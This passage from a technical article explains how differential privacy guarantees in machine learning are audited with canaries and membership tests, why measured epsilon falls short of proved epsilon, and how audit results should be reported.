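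In simulations with Gaussian noise, this bound kept improving as the number of canaries rose from 100 to 10 million, while the older one eventually got worse. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer bound raised the result from 3.33 to 4.70 on a CIFAR-10 model with a proved epsilon of 8.

To report an epsilon, the auditor has to assume a family of curves, such as the curves for Gaussian noise at different strengths, and find the most private curve that the test does not reject. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of the privacy to expect in practice.

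They also propose a game in which the auditor inserts one of k possible records in each position and guesses which one it was. For δ = 0, a guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), so a correct guess is stronger evidence when k is larger. With 50 options, 100 correct guesses out of 100 would raise the largest lower bound on ε that the audit can report from 3.49 to 7.38. However, this ε refers to replacing a record, and the attack has to pick the right record out of 50.

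### When more canaries cannot close the gap

Multi-run audits can approach the true epsilon, but Keinan and colleagues prove that for some algorithms a single-run audit cannot, however many canaries it uses. They trace the difference to unevenly exposed records, rare outputs and interference, and illustrate each with an extreme example of an algorithm whose epsilon is infinite at δ = 0.

The Name and Shame algorithm publishes one record chosen at random. With 1,000 canaries in the data, the auditor learns about one for certain and nothing useful about the others. One correct guess isn't enough for a positive lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, which takes at least five guesses, all correct. An auditor who can repeat the run would use a dataset of two records and see the canary published about half the time. A one-run audit needs many exposed records to detect a leak, even though differential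 privacy must protect every record, including the most exposed.

The All or Nothing algorithm shows the problem with rare outputs. It publishes its whole input with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best possible one-run attack guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + p/2 on average, or 50.05% for p = 1/1,000. Adding more canaries doesn't help, because a single run exposes either all of them or none.

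Interference arises when an output mixes many records. Suppose each record is a 0 or a 1, and the algorithm publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knew all but one of the records could work out the last with certainty. The guarantee has to hold against such a person, so the algorithm is not private at all. In a one-run audit, random coin flips set every record, and the auditor learns nothing about any single record from the published answer. With more than two records, the auditor can do no better than guess at random.

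Abstaining lets the auditor guess only about the most exposed canaries, which reduces the first problem but does not remove the other two. According to Keinan and colleagues' main theorem, the one-run bound approaches the true epsilon if and only if the number of canaries exposed to almost that extent grows without limit. Exposure here means how much the output reveals to someone who does not know the other coins. This condition holds for an algorithm that adds noise to each record separately, but not for one that publishes a single total.

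DP-SGD adds up gradients, so interference between canaries is the main difficulty. Giving each canary its own coordinate avoids this, but then there can be no more canaries than model parameters. Keinan and colleagues tried sharing coordinates in a simulation of DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and ε = 2. With 100 guesses, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. Sharing gave the auditor more high scores to choose from, but with even more canaries per coordinate, interference outweighed this benefit.

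They also let the auditor learn the true answer after each guess. Suppose two canaries share a coordinate, and the total shows that exactly one is present. The auditor can only guess at random for the first canary, but learning that answer reveals the answer for the second. The adaptive audit remains valid because the proof already allows the auditor to know the earlier answers. In a simulation of a single training step, the ordinary bound began to fall beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive bound kept rising.

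### Several canaries in several models

An auditor who can do a few hundred training runs can combine the two approaches. In the design of Pillutla and colleagues, the auditor draws K canaries at random from a fixed distribution, then trains one model with all K and another with only K − 1. The auditor tests all K canaries on the first model and a batch of canaries that were never inserted on the second. Repeating this n times with new canaries gives an average detection rate and an average false positive rate.

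The two training sets differ by only one record, so there is no group penalty. All the canaries come from the same distribution, so leaving out any one of them is statistically the same as leaving out any other, and one comparison model works for all K canaries. The privacy guarantee still applies when the canaries are chosen at random, because a guarantee that holds for every fixed pair of neighbouring datasets also holds on average over random pairs.

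This design uses detection rates, so the correlation between canaries matters again. Let μ₁ be the probability of detecting a canary and μ₂ the probability of detecting both of two canaries in the same model. The share of canaries detected in one model has variance

(μ₁ − μ₂) / K + (μ₂ − μ₁²).

If detections are independent, μ₂ equals μ₁² and the second term is zero, so K canaries reduce the variance by a factor of K. A positive correlation makes the reduction smaller. To account for this correlation, the auditor estimates μ₂ from the trained models, adds a margin for error and widens the confidence interval. This requires enough models to measure the correlation.

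More canaries also make each one harder to detect, because the others add randomness. Pillutla and colleagues recommend setting K to about √n, or 32 canaries for n = 1,000. On a program that publishes a sum with Gaussian noise, their method reached a lower bound of 0.85 with 4,096 trials, compared with 65,536 for a single canary. The saving was smaller for trained models. Using 16 canaries cut the number of runs by an average factor of 2.3 for specially designed records and 3.0 for random gradients, so an audit of 1,000 runs would need only between 330 and 430. These experiments used Wilson intervals, whose confidence level is approximate.

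### Using the scores themselves

Turning a score into a guess of "present" discards how high the score was. Agrawal and colleagues keep the scores and fit one Gaussian to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded canaries. They construct a 95% confidence region for the two means and two standard deviations, calculate epsilon for each combination in the region, and report the smallest epsilon.

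There is good reason to expect Gaussian scores for DP-SGD. The auditor adds up the noisy gradient along the canary's direction over all T steps and divides by √T. The result is only Gaussian noise if the canary was left out of training. Including the canary adds the clipping norm C at each step with probability q, the chance that the batch contains it, which shifts the mean score by √T × q × C. In the experiment, with 2,500 steps, q = 8.19% and C = 1, the shift was 4.1 and the standard deviation was about 2.6.

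They compared three one-run methods on CIFAR-10 models with a claimed epsilon of 8, first with correct code and then with three deliberate errors:

| Error in the code | True ε | Counting guesses | Trade-off curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
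| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

A bound above 8 reveals an error. Counting guesses found none of the three errors, the trade-off curve found two, and the Gaussian method found all three. The Gaussian method also gave higher bounds with 100 canaries than the other two methods did with nearly 2,500.

In return, the auditor has to assume that the scores are Gaussian and independent across canaries, and that the ordinary training data contributes nothing at the canary's coordinate. The auditor also needs to see every noisy gradient. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of a contribution from the training data, and estimate that the scores are very close to Gaussian at these settings. However, all three planted errors change the size of the noise or the signal but not the Gaussian shape. A program that reused a random seed for different parts of the model could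 give two canaries identical noise. The scores would then not be independent, and the stated confidence level would not apply. Counting guesses would still be valid, because it relies only on the coins.

### Canaries that interfere less

An auditor who sees only the finished model can't give each canary its own coordinate, but can choose canaries that interfere less with each other. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, do this in two stages. They first estimate how much removing a training image would change the model's score on that image and on others, and pick images that strongly affect their own score but have little effect on other canaries' scores. They then adjust the pixels to make each canary easier to detect, with a penalty when the model's internal representations of two canaries point in similar directions.

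On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, these canaries had a true positive rate of 31%. Mislabelled images reached 22%, an earlier optimisation method 15%, and random images 5%, which is no better than chance. The penalty cut the measured interference by about a factor of ten and raised the true positive rate from 11% to 31%.

The design assumes that canaries with dissimilar representations will not interfere with each other. The argument for this is exact only for a simple linear model and is a heuristic for neural networks. If the assumption fails, the audit becomes weaker but the bound remains valid, because coin flips still decide which canaries are included. This makes the assumption much safer than one about the shape of the noise.

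The benefit for differential privacy audits is less clear. In a separate test, the new canaries did about as well as those from the earlier optimisation method, but took 1.2 hours to produce instead of 96 to 120. Preparing them requires three extra training runs, so the whole audit takes four. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that multi-run audits still detect more.

### Auditing a model that already exists

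Outsiders usually cannot add anything to a commercial model's training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this situation. The auditor collects some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be, then tests whether the model behaves differently on the two groups.

If coin flips don't decide which records are used for training, the members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In the paper's example, the known members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. An attacker can often tell them apart by vocabulary and topic alone. If the attacker guesses 800 out of 1,000 correctly this way, the one-run formula returns a lower bound of 1.25 on epsilon, even for an algorithm that ignores its data and so has an epsilon of 0.

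The correction uses a propensity score, the probability that a record is a member given only its content. For a record with propensity π, the highest possible success rate for a guess of "present" is

π × e^ε / (π × e^ε + 1 − π).

With π = 80%, a guess can be right 80% of the time at ε = 0 and 91.6% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 50% and 73.1% for a fair coin. Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections based on these scores. One treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and removes it from the total. The other adjusts each guess individually and usually gives a higher bound.

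Both corrections assume that the records are independent draws and that the auditor can estimate the propensity scores well. The second assumption is harder to defend. If the attack uses a clue that the propensity model misses, such as a change in formatting, the audit will count that clue as memorization and report too high a bound. Cebere and colleagues allow for sampling error in the scores and reject propensity models that fit badly, but an auditor cannot be sure of having found every clue. If the groups hardly overlap, the propensity scores are close to 0 or 1, and even a correct audit can show very little.

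Tests of the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on GPT-2-small, a language model, used artificially generated images and text as non-members. The corrected bounds were above zero in both cases and stayed similar when the propensities were estimated in different ways. Developers could make such audits much easier by setting aside a random selection of records before training and later giving auditors samples of both the held-out and the training records. The two groups would then have the same distribution, so the ordinary one-run methods would need no propensity correction.

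## What explains the gap between measured and proved epsilon

Most audits, whether they train one model or thousands, produce a lower bound well below the proved epsilon, and an auditor cannot tell from these two numbers alone where the true epsilon lies. The auditor may have made too few runs, used a weak attack or canary, or had less access than the proof allows an attacker. The proof may also overstate epsilon. Several of these causes often apply at once, so it helps to vary one thing at a time and see whether the lower bound or the proved epsilon changes.

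| Possible cause | Test | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Compare the bound with the repetition ceiling, then add runs | The bound is close to the ceiling, or rises with more runs |
| Weak attack or canary | Try stronger canaries, and attack a version without noise | A new canary raises the bound, or the bound stays low even without noise |
| Less access than the proof allows | Let the auditor fix the starting weights, see every step or insert gradients | The bound rises with access |
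| Loose proof | Recalculate epsilon with a tighter analysis | The proved epsilon falls |

### Testing each cause

Too few runs can weaken even a bound that is far below the repetition ceiling, so it is more informative to compare the bound with what the best possible attack would give if the proof were exact. Suppose an algorithm with Gaussian noise has a proved epsilon of 10 at δ = 10^(−5), which corresponds to μ = 2, and the auditor makes 100 runs per dataset. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the best attack errs about 16% of the time in each direction. Sixteen errors in each direction give a lower bound on μ of 1.37 at 95% confidence, which converts to an epsilon of 6.3, far below the ceiling of 21.1 for the same conversion. An auditor who gets 6 has therefore done about as well as can be expected with 100 runs per dataset, and needs more runs to find out whether there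 is a real gap.

To test the attack, the auditor can remove the noise from the algorithm, which makes the true epsilon infinite. A good attack should then give a bound close to the ceiling set by the number of runs. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard backdoor attack on clothing images, which adds a small white square to some training images and gives them a chosen label. Even without noise, it never gave a bound above 0.11, although the ceiling was 4.54. The bound was low because the backdoor relied on large gradients, which clipping shrinks, rather than because of noise or too few runs.

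The ClipBKD canary points in the direction in which the training data vary least. Ordinary gradients rarely point that way, so the canary's gradient stands out even after clipping. With fixed starting weights and no noise, the attack reached the highest epsilon that its number of repetitions could establish. This result is only a minimum requirement, since an attack can achieve it and still perform badly once noise is added.

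The choice of canary can greatly change the measured bound even when the attack stays the same. Modi and colleagues trained models to classify coloured digits, in which each class had one unusual colour. A canary from a minority group gave a bound of 1.145, and one from a majority group gave 0.043.

Access includes what the auditor knows before training starts, such as the starting weights. When Jagielski and colleagues drew new random weights for each model instead of fixing them, their bounds fell sharply:

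| Spread of the starting weights | Bound at a proved ε of 8 | Bound without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 1.85 | 4.54 |
| Half the usual spread | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Usual spread | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Twice the usual spread | 0.05 | 0.09 |

These figures are for a clipping norm of 1. The attack in the last row gives almost the same result with no noise, so that row alone does not show that DP-SGD is far more private than its proof implies.

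Modi and colleagues separate what an auditor can see during training from what the auditor can insert. The auditor may see every intermediate model or only the final one (the "hidden state" setting), and may insert either a real record or an arbitrary gradient. If the bound rises when the auditor sees more, that could mean that hiding the intermediate models protects people, or that nobody has yet found a good attack on the final model alone.

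The last test is to recalculate the proved epsilon with a newer privacy accountant, which a developer can do without training another model. According to Jagielski and colleagues, by 2020 better analysis had improved the bounds for DP-SGD by more than a factor of 1,000 over the simplest method. An audit limits how much further the proved epsilon can fall. If the proved epsilon is 4 and the audited lower bound is 0.46, no correct proof can lower epsilon by more than a factor of 8.7 for the same algorithm and threat model, unless the audit is one of the few whose lower bound is too high by chance.

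### How better attacks narrowed the gap

In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues measured an epsilon within about a factor of 10 of the proved one, and within a factor of 4.2 to 7.7 when they fixed the starting weights. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues came much closer, but only with an auditor who saw every training step and inserted gradients.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, gave the auditor only the final model but chose starting weights that made the attack easier. They trained a model without privacy on similar data, then started DP-SGD from its weights. The model already fitted ordinary images well, so their gradients were small and the canary, a blank image, stood out more. On handwritten digits, five rounds of training without privacy cut the average gradient norm at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51.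 The audited epsilon rose from 3.41 to 6.48, against a proved epsilon of 10.

On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the bound from 0.69 to 4.96. Training on only 1,000 records raised the bounds further, to 7.21 for digits and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. These starting weights are a fair choice for an audit because the proof covers any starting point. They are also fairly realistic, since developers often start private training from a public model trained by someone else.

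Each audit used only 100 models per dataset, and the published figures are averages over five audits. The next table compares these averages with the calculated result of the best possible attack using the same number of runs, assuming its error counts equaled their expected values and the auditor fixed the threshold beforehand.

| Proved ε | Best possible attack | Reported for digits | Reported for CIFAR-10 |
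|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.89 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.48 | 4.96 |

The reported bounds for digits are only slightly higher than the calculated ones, probably because Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold using the same scores they used to compute the bound. The small number of models could therefore account for most of the gap between 6.48 and 10. The attack on digits may have been close to the best possible, but 100 models per dataset are too few to show it. The shortfall is larger for CIFAR-10, so a weaker attack probably contributed there as well as the small number of models.

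They also audited models in which DP-SGD trained only the last layer, with 500 models per dataset. The starting weights made little difference in such a simple model. At a proved epsilon of 10, they reported a measured epsilon of 9.33 with chosen starting weights and 9.19 with ordinary ones. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 8.30 and 7.69.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, asked whether releasing only the final model improves privacy. An image canary is poorly suited to this question because its gradient may fall below the clipping norm during training, which gives it less influence than the proof allows, and because the auditor has to infer its presence indirectly from the model's loss. Cebere et al. instead let the auditor insert a gradient directly. The auditor chooses this gradient before training,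 setting it to the clipping norm C at one model parameter and zero everywhere else. The score is how far that parameter has moved by the end of training.

When the auditor inserted this gradient at every step, the lower bound matched the proved epsilon, even though the auditor saw only the final model. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gives no extra protection to a record used in every step. The attack works because ordinary gradients in a large model are spread over many parameters. With 128 images in a batch and 62,006 parameters, the images together contribute roughly 0.002 × C to each parameter, while the canary contributes C to a single parameter. A network with 68 parameters was harder to audit, and the auditor first had to simulate training to find a parameter that ordinary data barely changed.

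A gap remained when the auditor inserted the gradient only at every 5th or 25th step, because the steps without an insertion still add noise. The experiments used 250 insertions and noise with a standard deviation of 4C per step. If ordinary gradients contribute nothing to the chosen parameter, the insertions move it by 250C in total (before scaling by the learning rate and batch size), while the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of steps.

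| Gradient inserted | Training steps | μ of the attack | ε at δ = 10^(−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 3.95 | 24 |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | 1.77 | 8.6 |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | 0.79 | 3.3 |

The proved epsilon is about 24 in all three cases. The noise added between insertions doesn't lower it, because the canary could change the model in a way that alters all later gradients, and those gradients could preserve or even strengthen the evidence of the canary.

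To test whether that can happen, Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss function. They inserted the canary once, at the first step. Every later gradient pushed the parameter one way if it was above a cut-off and the other way if it was below. When batches were large relative to the noise, these pushes preserved the evidence of the canary, and the audit again matched the proof. With small batches, the noise erased part of that evidence, and the bound settled at a lower value that was still above zero. An attacker with this much control should be close to the worst case, so the remaining gap is good evidence that the proof is loose for small batches when only the final model is public, although only a better proof could confirm this.

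These figures are historical. Later corrections by Dorseuil and colleagues lower the bounds from both 2024 audits, though only slightly for the one with inserted gradients at large epsilons, and the general trend remains. A large part of the gap in 2020 came from weak attacks and restricted access, so a large gap in a new audit is poor evidence that the algorithm is more private than has been proved.

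### A filter that removes the measured leak

Modi and colleagues approached the gap from the other direction and tried to make an algorithm harder to audit without changing its proof. After each pass through the data, their version of DP-SGD drops the five records in each class with the largest gradients. Canaries have unusually large gradients, so the filter tends to remove them early. Over 100 passes it discards 8.3% of the digit images. At a proved epsilon of 10, the model's accuracy on new digits fell from 98.6% to 97.9%, and the audited epsilon fell to almost zero for most canaries:

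| Canary added to the digits | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 |

The proved epsilon is 10 with or without the filter. Suppose the canary has the largest gradient in its class. The filter drops the canary and four ordinary records if the canary is in the data, and five ordinary records if it is not. The remaining datasets still differ by the fifth ordinary record, so the proof must still cover a one-record difference. But an audit that measures the loss on the canary is now testing a record that is no longer in the training data.

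The small number of runs does not seem to explain the low results. Using 1,000 models instead of 400 raised the bound for the blank image from 3.71 to only 4.01 without the filter, and from 0 to 0.09 with it. If the attack erred about equally often in each direction, a bound of 4.01 implies error rates of about 29%, and unlimited runs would raise the bound to roughly 5. The attack would then account for the remaining gap to 10.

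However, the step from 3.71 to 4.01 understates how much the extra models helped, because both figures use a threshold chosen on the same scores and assume a Gaussian curve. The same experiment gives a different picture when half of the models serve only to choose the threshold:

| Calculation, without the filter | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve, same scores for threshold and bound | 3.71 | 4.01 |
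| Gaussian curve, half of the models held out | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Direct bound, half of the models held out | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With the filter, both calculations that used held-out models gave zero for either number of models. Without it, the direct bound rose almost fivefold, so anyone testing whether an audit has enough runs should track a valid bound rather than an inflated one.

Modi and colleagues give two possible explanations for the near-zero results. The filtered algorithm may be more private than the theory predicts, or current audits that insert records may miss some leakage. Some of their checks support the first explanation. They tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter still caught it within 17 of the 100 passes on average. They also tested whether the filter exposes ordinary records. Across 1,000 models, no ordinary digit gave a bound as high as the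 canary gave without the filter, and the bound for the worst case was zero with a held-out threshold.

The results were different when the attacks inserted gradients. In one attack, 500 copies of a gradient stayed just below the filter's cut-off, and the audit returned a bound of 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, two groups of gradients cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the bound from 4.43 to 27.26. With 200 models per dataset, the calculation can return at most 27.26 if each error rate gets its own 95% limit, so the attacks apparently made no errors.

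These bounds concern groups of hundreds of records and do not contradict a proved epsilon of 10 for one record. The attacker also needed to know the filter's settings, and attempts to reproduce the cancelling attack with real inputs failed. Still, the filter targets records that look unusual in a particular way, while the definition of epsilon covers every possible record, so it seems safer to read the result as protection against known image canaries than as a smaller true epsilon. Modi and colleagues caution that their measure is not a formal guarantee against all attacks, and call it a "moving target" that will change as people develop new ones.

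### When the measured bound is higher

None of the four causes can explain a valid lower bound above the proved epsilon. Unless such a result is due to chance or a mistake in the audit, the guarantee must be false for the code as it runs. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in 2022 in Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with public code. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 at δ = 10^(−5), an ε about thirty times smaller than the state of the art.

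The auditors made a canary by giving a digit image a wrong label and drawing a small checkerboard in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and guessed "present" if a model's loss on the canary was below 2.64. This gave a lower bound on epsilon of 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value, with a probability of at most 10^(−10) that the bound is wrong.

The cause was the second division by the batch size, here 4,096. The method clips each layer's input to a norm of 1 and the error signal that training sends back through the layer to 0.01, so one example can change the layer's gradient by up to 0.01. The developers set the noise as if one example could change it by only 0.01/4,096.

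A simple check of gradient size would have caught this. The gradient of a whole batch can never exceed the batch size times the largest influence of one example. The developers' figures put that limit at 4,096 × 0.01/4,096 = 0.01, but the actual gradients were larger. An audited bound above the claimed epsilon shows that something is wrong, but not how large the error is. Here the noise was so weak that the true epsilon was probably far above 2.79. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

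Even when the code matches its published description, the proof may cover a slightly different algorithm. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual analysis covers a noisy sum of gradients, whereas many programs divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless, but if the number depends on how many records the data contain, adding one record also changes the size of the noise.

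Suppose a batch has 100 records and the canary makes it 101. Dividing by the batch size then makes the noise about 1% smaller in every coordinate of the gradient. An attacker can learn almost nothing about such a small change from one coordinate. With 5,000 coordinates, an attacker who knows all the other records can estimate the noise level with a standard error of 1%, so the change starts to be detectable. Modern models have millions of coordinates, which makes the change easier still to detect.

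Wang and colleagues audited single training steps from four published methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. All four leaked more than the usual analysis permits. Earlier audits missed the problem because they tested versions without the division. The experiments used small datasets because a tight audit at realistic sizes takes too much computation, so the results do not show how much a typical large model is affected.

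### Confidence and replication

A reported violation needs a much higher confidence level than an ordinary lower bound. Suppose one audited program in 100 has a violation, and the audit detects 80% of violations but also flags 5% of correct programs. Then 10,000 audits will produce 80 genuine findings and 495 false alarms, so only 14% of the reported violations are real. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the auditor makes enough extra runs to keep the 80% detection rate, that share rises to 89%. In a large audit, the higher confidence level lowers the repetition ceiling only slightly.

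The last-layer audits of Annamalai and De Cristofaro show how easily a false alarm can arise. At proved epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, the highest of five bounds exceeded the proved value, at 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28. They treated the excess as noise because it was within one standard deviation and the averages were below the proved values, at 0.67, 1.62 and 3.64.

Repeating the audit with new models guards against this kind of luck. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a correct program fails two independent audits only once in 400 times. But running the same script again does not catch a mistake in the script, such as a reused random seed or the wrong definition of neighbouring datasets, and an error probability of 10^(−10) does not account for such mistakes. A second person should write a new script for the replication, working from the description of the algorithm and its guarantee. If the auditors find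 a suspected bug, they can correct it and repeat the attack. The bound should then fall below the claimed epsilon. If it does not, they have either missed another bug or made a mistake in the audit.

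## Reporting an audit with few repetitions

A second auditor can replicate an audit only if the original report gives enough detail. A sentence such as "the audited epsilon is 1.9" is not enough, because readers can't tell which method produced the number. Suppose an attack produces 80 true positives and 4 false positives in 200 runs on each dataset. At 95% confidence, these counts give a lower bound of 1.88 with the standard Clopper-Pearson procedure and about 2.0 with the log-Katz interval. If the auditor assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve, the same counts give 5.4 at δ = 10^(−5).

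### What to include

1. The raw counts: true positives, false positives and the number of runs on each dataset. With these four numbers, a reader can recalculate the bound by another method or at another confidence level.
2. The number of independent runs behind the bound, separate from runs used for anything else. Fatima and colleagues generated 10,000 networks from each dataset, but used 8,000 of them to train and tune their attacks. Their bounds come from the other 2,000. The report should also explain how the runs got their random seeds.
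3. The confidence level, and how the auditor divided the error probability between the rates.
4. The interval method, such as Clopper-Pearson, log-Katz or a Bayesian interval with its prior.
5. How and when the auditor chose the threshold. "Fixed beforehand, using 100 pilot models" is enough, and "we used the optimal threshold" is not. Dorseuil and colleagues list three earlier papers that do not make this clear.
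6. The stopping point: a number of runs fixed in advance, or the rule of a sequential test. Any earlier audit that the auditor abandoned belongs here too.
7. The value of δ, both in the claim and in the calculation.
8. The neighbouring relation and the unit it protects. In the audit by Aketi and colleagues, the datasets differ by one user with up to 64 texts, so their epsilon is not comparable with one for a single text.
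9. The attacker's access: what the auditor could see, insert and fix, including the starting weights.
10. Every attack and canary that the auditor tried, including the failures, and any correction for reporting the best one.
11. Any assumed shape of the privacy loss. Only assumptions that enter the bound can invalidate it. Aketi and colleagues assume Gaussian behaviour when they design their attack score, but they calculate the bound from error counts, so a wrong assumption would only weaken the attack.

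### The ceiling beside the result

An auditor who reports "epsilon is at least 1.2" should print the repetition ceiling next to it, which is the bound a perfect attack would give with the same number of runs. With 20 runs per dataset, the ceiling is 1.60 at 95% confidence. Sixteen true positives and no false positives give a bound of 1.21, only 0.4 below the ceiling. The small number of runs is the main limit here, and the true epsilon could be far above 1.6. With 1,000 runs per dataset, the ceiling is 5.60, so a bound of 1.2 would reflect the attack's own error rates much more.

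Auditors must calculate the ceiling using the same method, confidence level and number of runs as the bound. If the ceiling is below the claimed epsilon, they should state in the report that the audit could not have refuted the claim.

Fatima and colleagues set randomised response to an epsilon of 15, and their bound was 6.295 for all 30 connections in each network. Their appendix explains that the attack made no errors and that 6.295 is the highest bound that 2,000 runs per dataset can give. Without that explanation, the ratio they print of the bound to the claimed epsilon, 0.42, would suggest that the program leaks less than half of what its guarantee permits.

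### Averages over several audits

Papers often repeat an audit a few times and report the mean lower bound with a standard deviation, but this is not a confidence statement about epsilon. Suppose an auditor splits the 200 runs per dataset into five audits of 40. Each audit has 16 true positives. One has no false positives, and the other four have one each. The lower bound is 1.04 for the first audit and 0.64 for each of the others, so the auditor reports 0.72 ± 0.18. A reader might take this to mean that epsilon is probably between 0.5 and 0.9. Pooling the five audits gives 80 true positives and 4 false positives, which puts epsilon at 1.88 or more with 95% confidence.

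The standard deviation measures how much the bound varies from one audit to the next, not how far the bound is from the true epsilon. Running more audits of the same size would not bring the mean bound closer to the true epsilon.

The mean of several lower bounds can also be too high. For an algorithm with an epsilon of 1, a procedure might return 0 in 96% of audits and 10 in the other 4%. It meets the 95% requirement here because it is wrong only 4% of the time. But the mean of five independent bounds exceeds 1 if any of them is 10, which happens 18% of the time.

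Dorseuil and colleagues report means and standard deviations over 16 seeds, which is reasonable for comparing methods. Their reproduction of the audit by Nasr and colleagues, at a proved epsilon of 1, gave 0.54 ± 0.62 without correction. One standard deviation above that mean is 1.16, so some of the 16 audits may well have exceeded the proved value. An auditor who had run only one of those would have reported a violation.

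The auditor can add up the counts from several audits and calculate one bound if the audits used the same canary and independent models, and if the threshold and the number of audits were fixed in advance. Otherwise the report should list every audit separately.

### What "no leakage detected" needs

A lower bound of zero is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the smallest epsilon that the audit would probably have detected. A workable definition is the smallest true epsilon at which 80% of audits using the best possible attack would produce a lower bound above zero.

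With 200 runs per dataset, an audit will probably detect leakage only if its attack has a TPR of about 59% at an FPR of 41%. Such an attack is possible at an epsilon of 0.37 if the program outputs only "present" or "absent" and is equally accurate in both cases. If the program adds Gaussian noise, the attack is possible only at an epsilon of about 1.8, for δ = 10^(−5) and a threshold halfway between the two means. An auditor of Gaussian noise who finds nothing in 200 runs per dataset could therefore write, "We detected no leakage. An attack as strong as the noise permits would probably have detected leakage if epsilon were 1.8 or more, but we do not know whether ours was that strong."

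The calculation assumes an ideal attack, so to find out what a real attack can detect, the auditor can try it on a program with a known epsilon. Fatima and colleagues did this with randomised response. At a true epsilon of 0.1, their simplest attack, which checks whether the target connection appears in the output, gave average bounds of only 0.022 and 0.025 on the two networks. This fits the calculation, in which the smallest detectable epsilon for 2,000 runs is about 0.12. For PrivGraph, a program that rebuilds a network from noisy summaries, every bound on an email network was zero, even at a claimed epsilon of 15. Fatima and colleagues note that they tested only 30 of the network's 745 connections, so others could leak more.

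### Three uses, three standards

Dorseuil and colleagues accept bounds with an uncorrected threshold as informative estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds. Evidence that a developer's claim is false must meet a third, stricter standard.

| Use | What the auditor has to do | Suitable wording for 80 and 4 in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory estimate | Disclose every choice and assumption | "The observed rates correspond to an epsilon of about 3.0 for this attack" |
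| Certified lower bound | Fix all choices before seeing the scores, use a valid interval, and correct for every canary among which the best was chosen | "Epsilon is at least 1.88 at 95% confidence" |
| Evidence of a violation | Meet the second standard, match the claim's δ and neighbouring relation, assume nothing that the claim does not, use a higher confidence level, and replicate | "At 99.9% confidence, the program does not satisfy the claimed epsilon of 1" |

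An exploratory estimate helps a researcher decide which canary to pursue or whether an audit is worth running. The auditor may base it on the best of many thresholds or on a Gaussian curve, as long as they don't report it as "at least" some value or give it a confidence level.

The other two uses differ in who is affected by a mistake. A certified bound that is too low is only less informative, but a wrong accusation may lead developers to spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist, or a regulator to penalise a company that kept its promise. The counts of 80 and 4 meet the statistical part of the strictest standard for a claimed epsilon of 1, because they still give a bound of 1.33 at 99.9% confidence. If the claim were 1.5, the 95% bound would exceed it but the 99.9% bound would not, so the auditor should run a new audit before accusing anyone.

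### Two model reports

Both of these invented audits test an image classifier that a developer trained with DP-SGD.

| Item | Small audit | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−5), for adding or removing one image | The same |
| Access | Final model only; auditor fixed the starting weights | The same |
| Canaries and attacks | One mislabelled image, one attack based on its loss | The same |
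| Threshold | Fixed beforehand, from 100 pilot models | The same |
| Stopping point | Number of runs fixed beforehand | The same |
| Independent runs per dataset | 5, each with a new seed | 200, each with a new seed |
| True positives | 4 of 5 | 80 of 200 |
| False positives | 1 of 5 | 4 of 200 |
| Method | Clopper-Pearson, 2.5% error per rate, δ subtracted, no assumed curve | The same |
| Raw estimate of ε | 1.39 | 3.00 |
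| Lower bound on ε at 95% confidence | 0 | 1.88 |
| Repetition ceiling | 0 | 3.98 |
| Smallest ε probably detectable | None | About 1.8 for Gaussian noise and an ideal attack |

The small audit could not have produced a positive lower bound on ε. Even with 5 true positives and no false positives, the lower limit on the TPR would be 47.8% and the upper limit on the FPR 52.2%. At 95% confidence, the standard procedure needs at least 6 runs per dataset to produce a positive bound, and the largest bound it can produce with 6 is 0.16.

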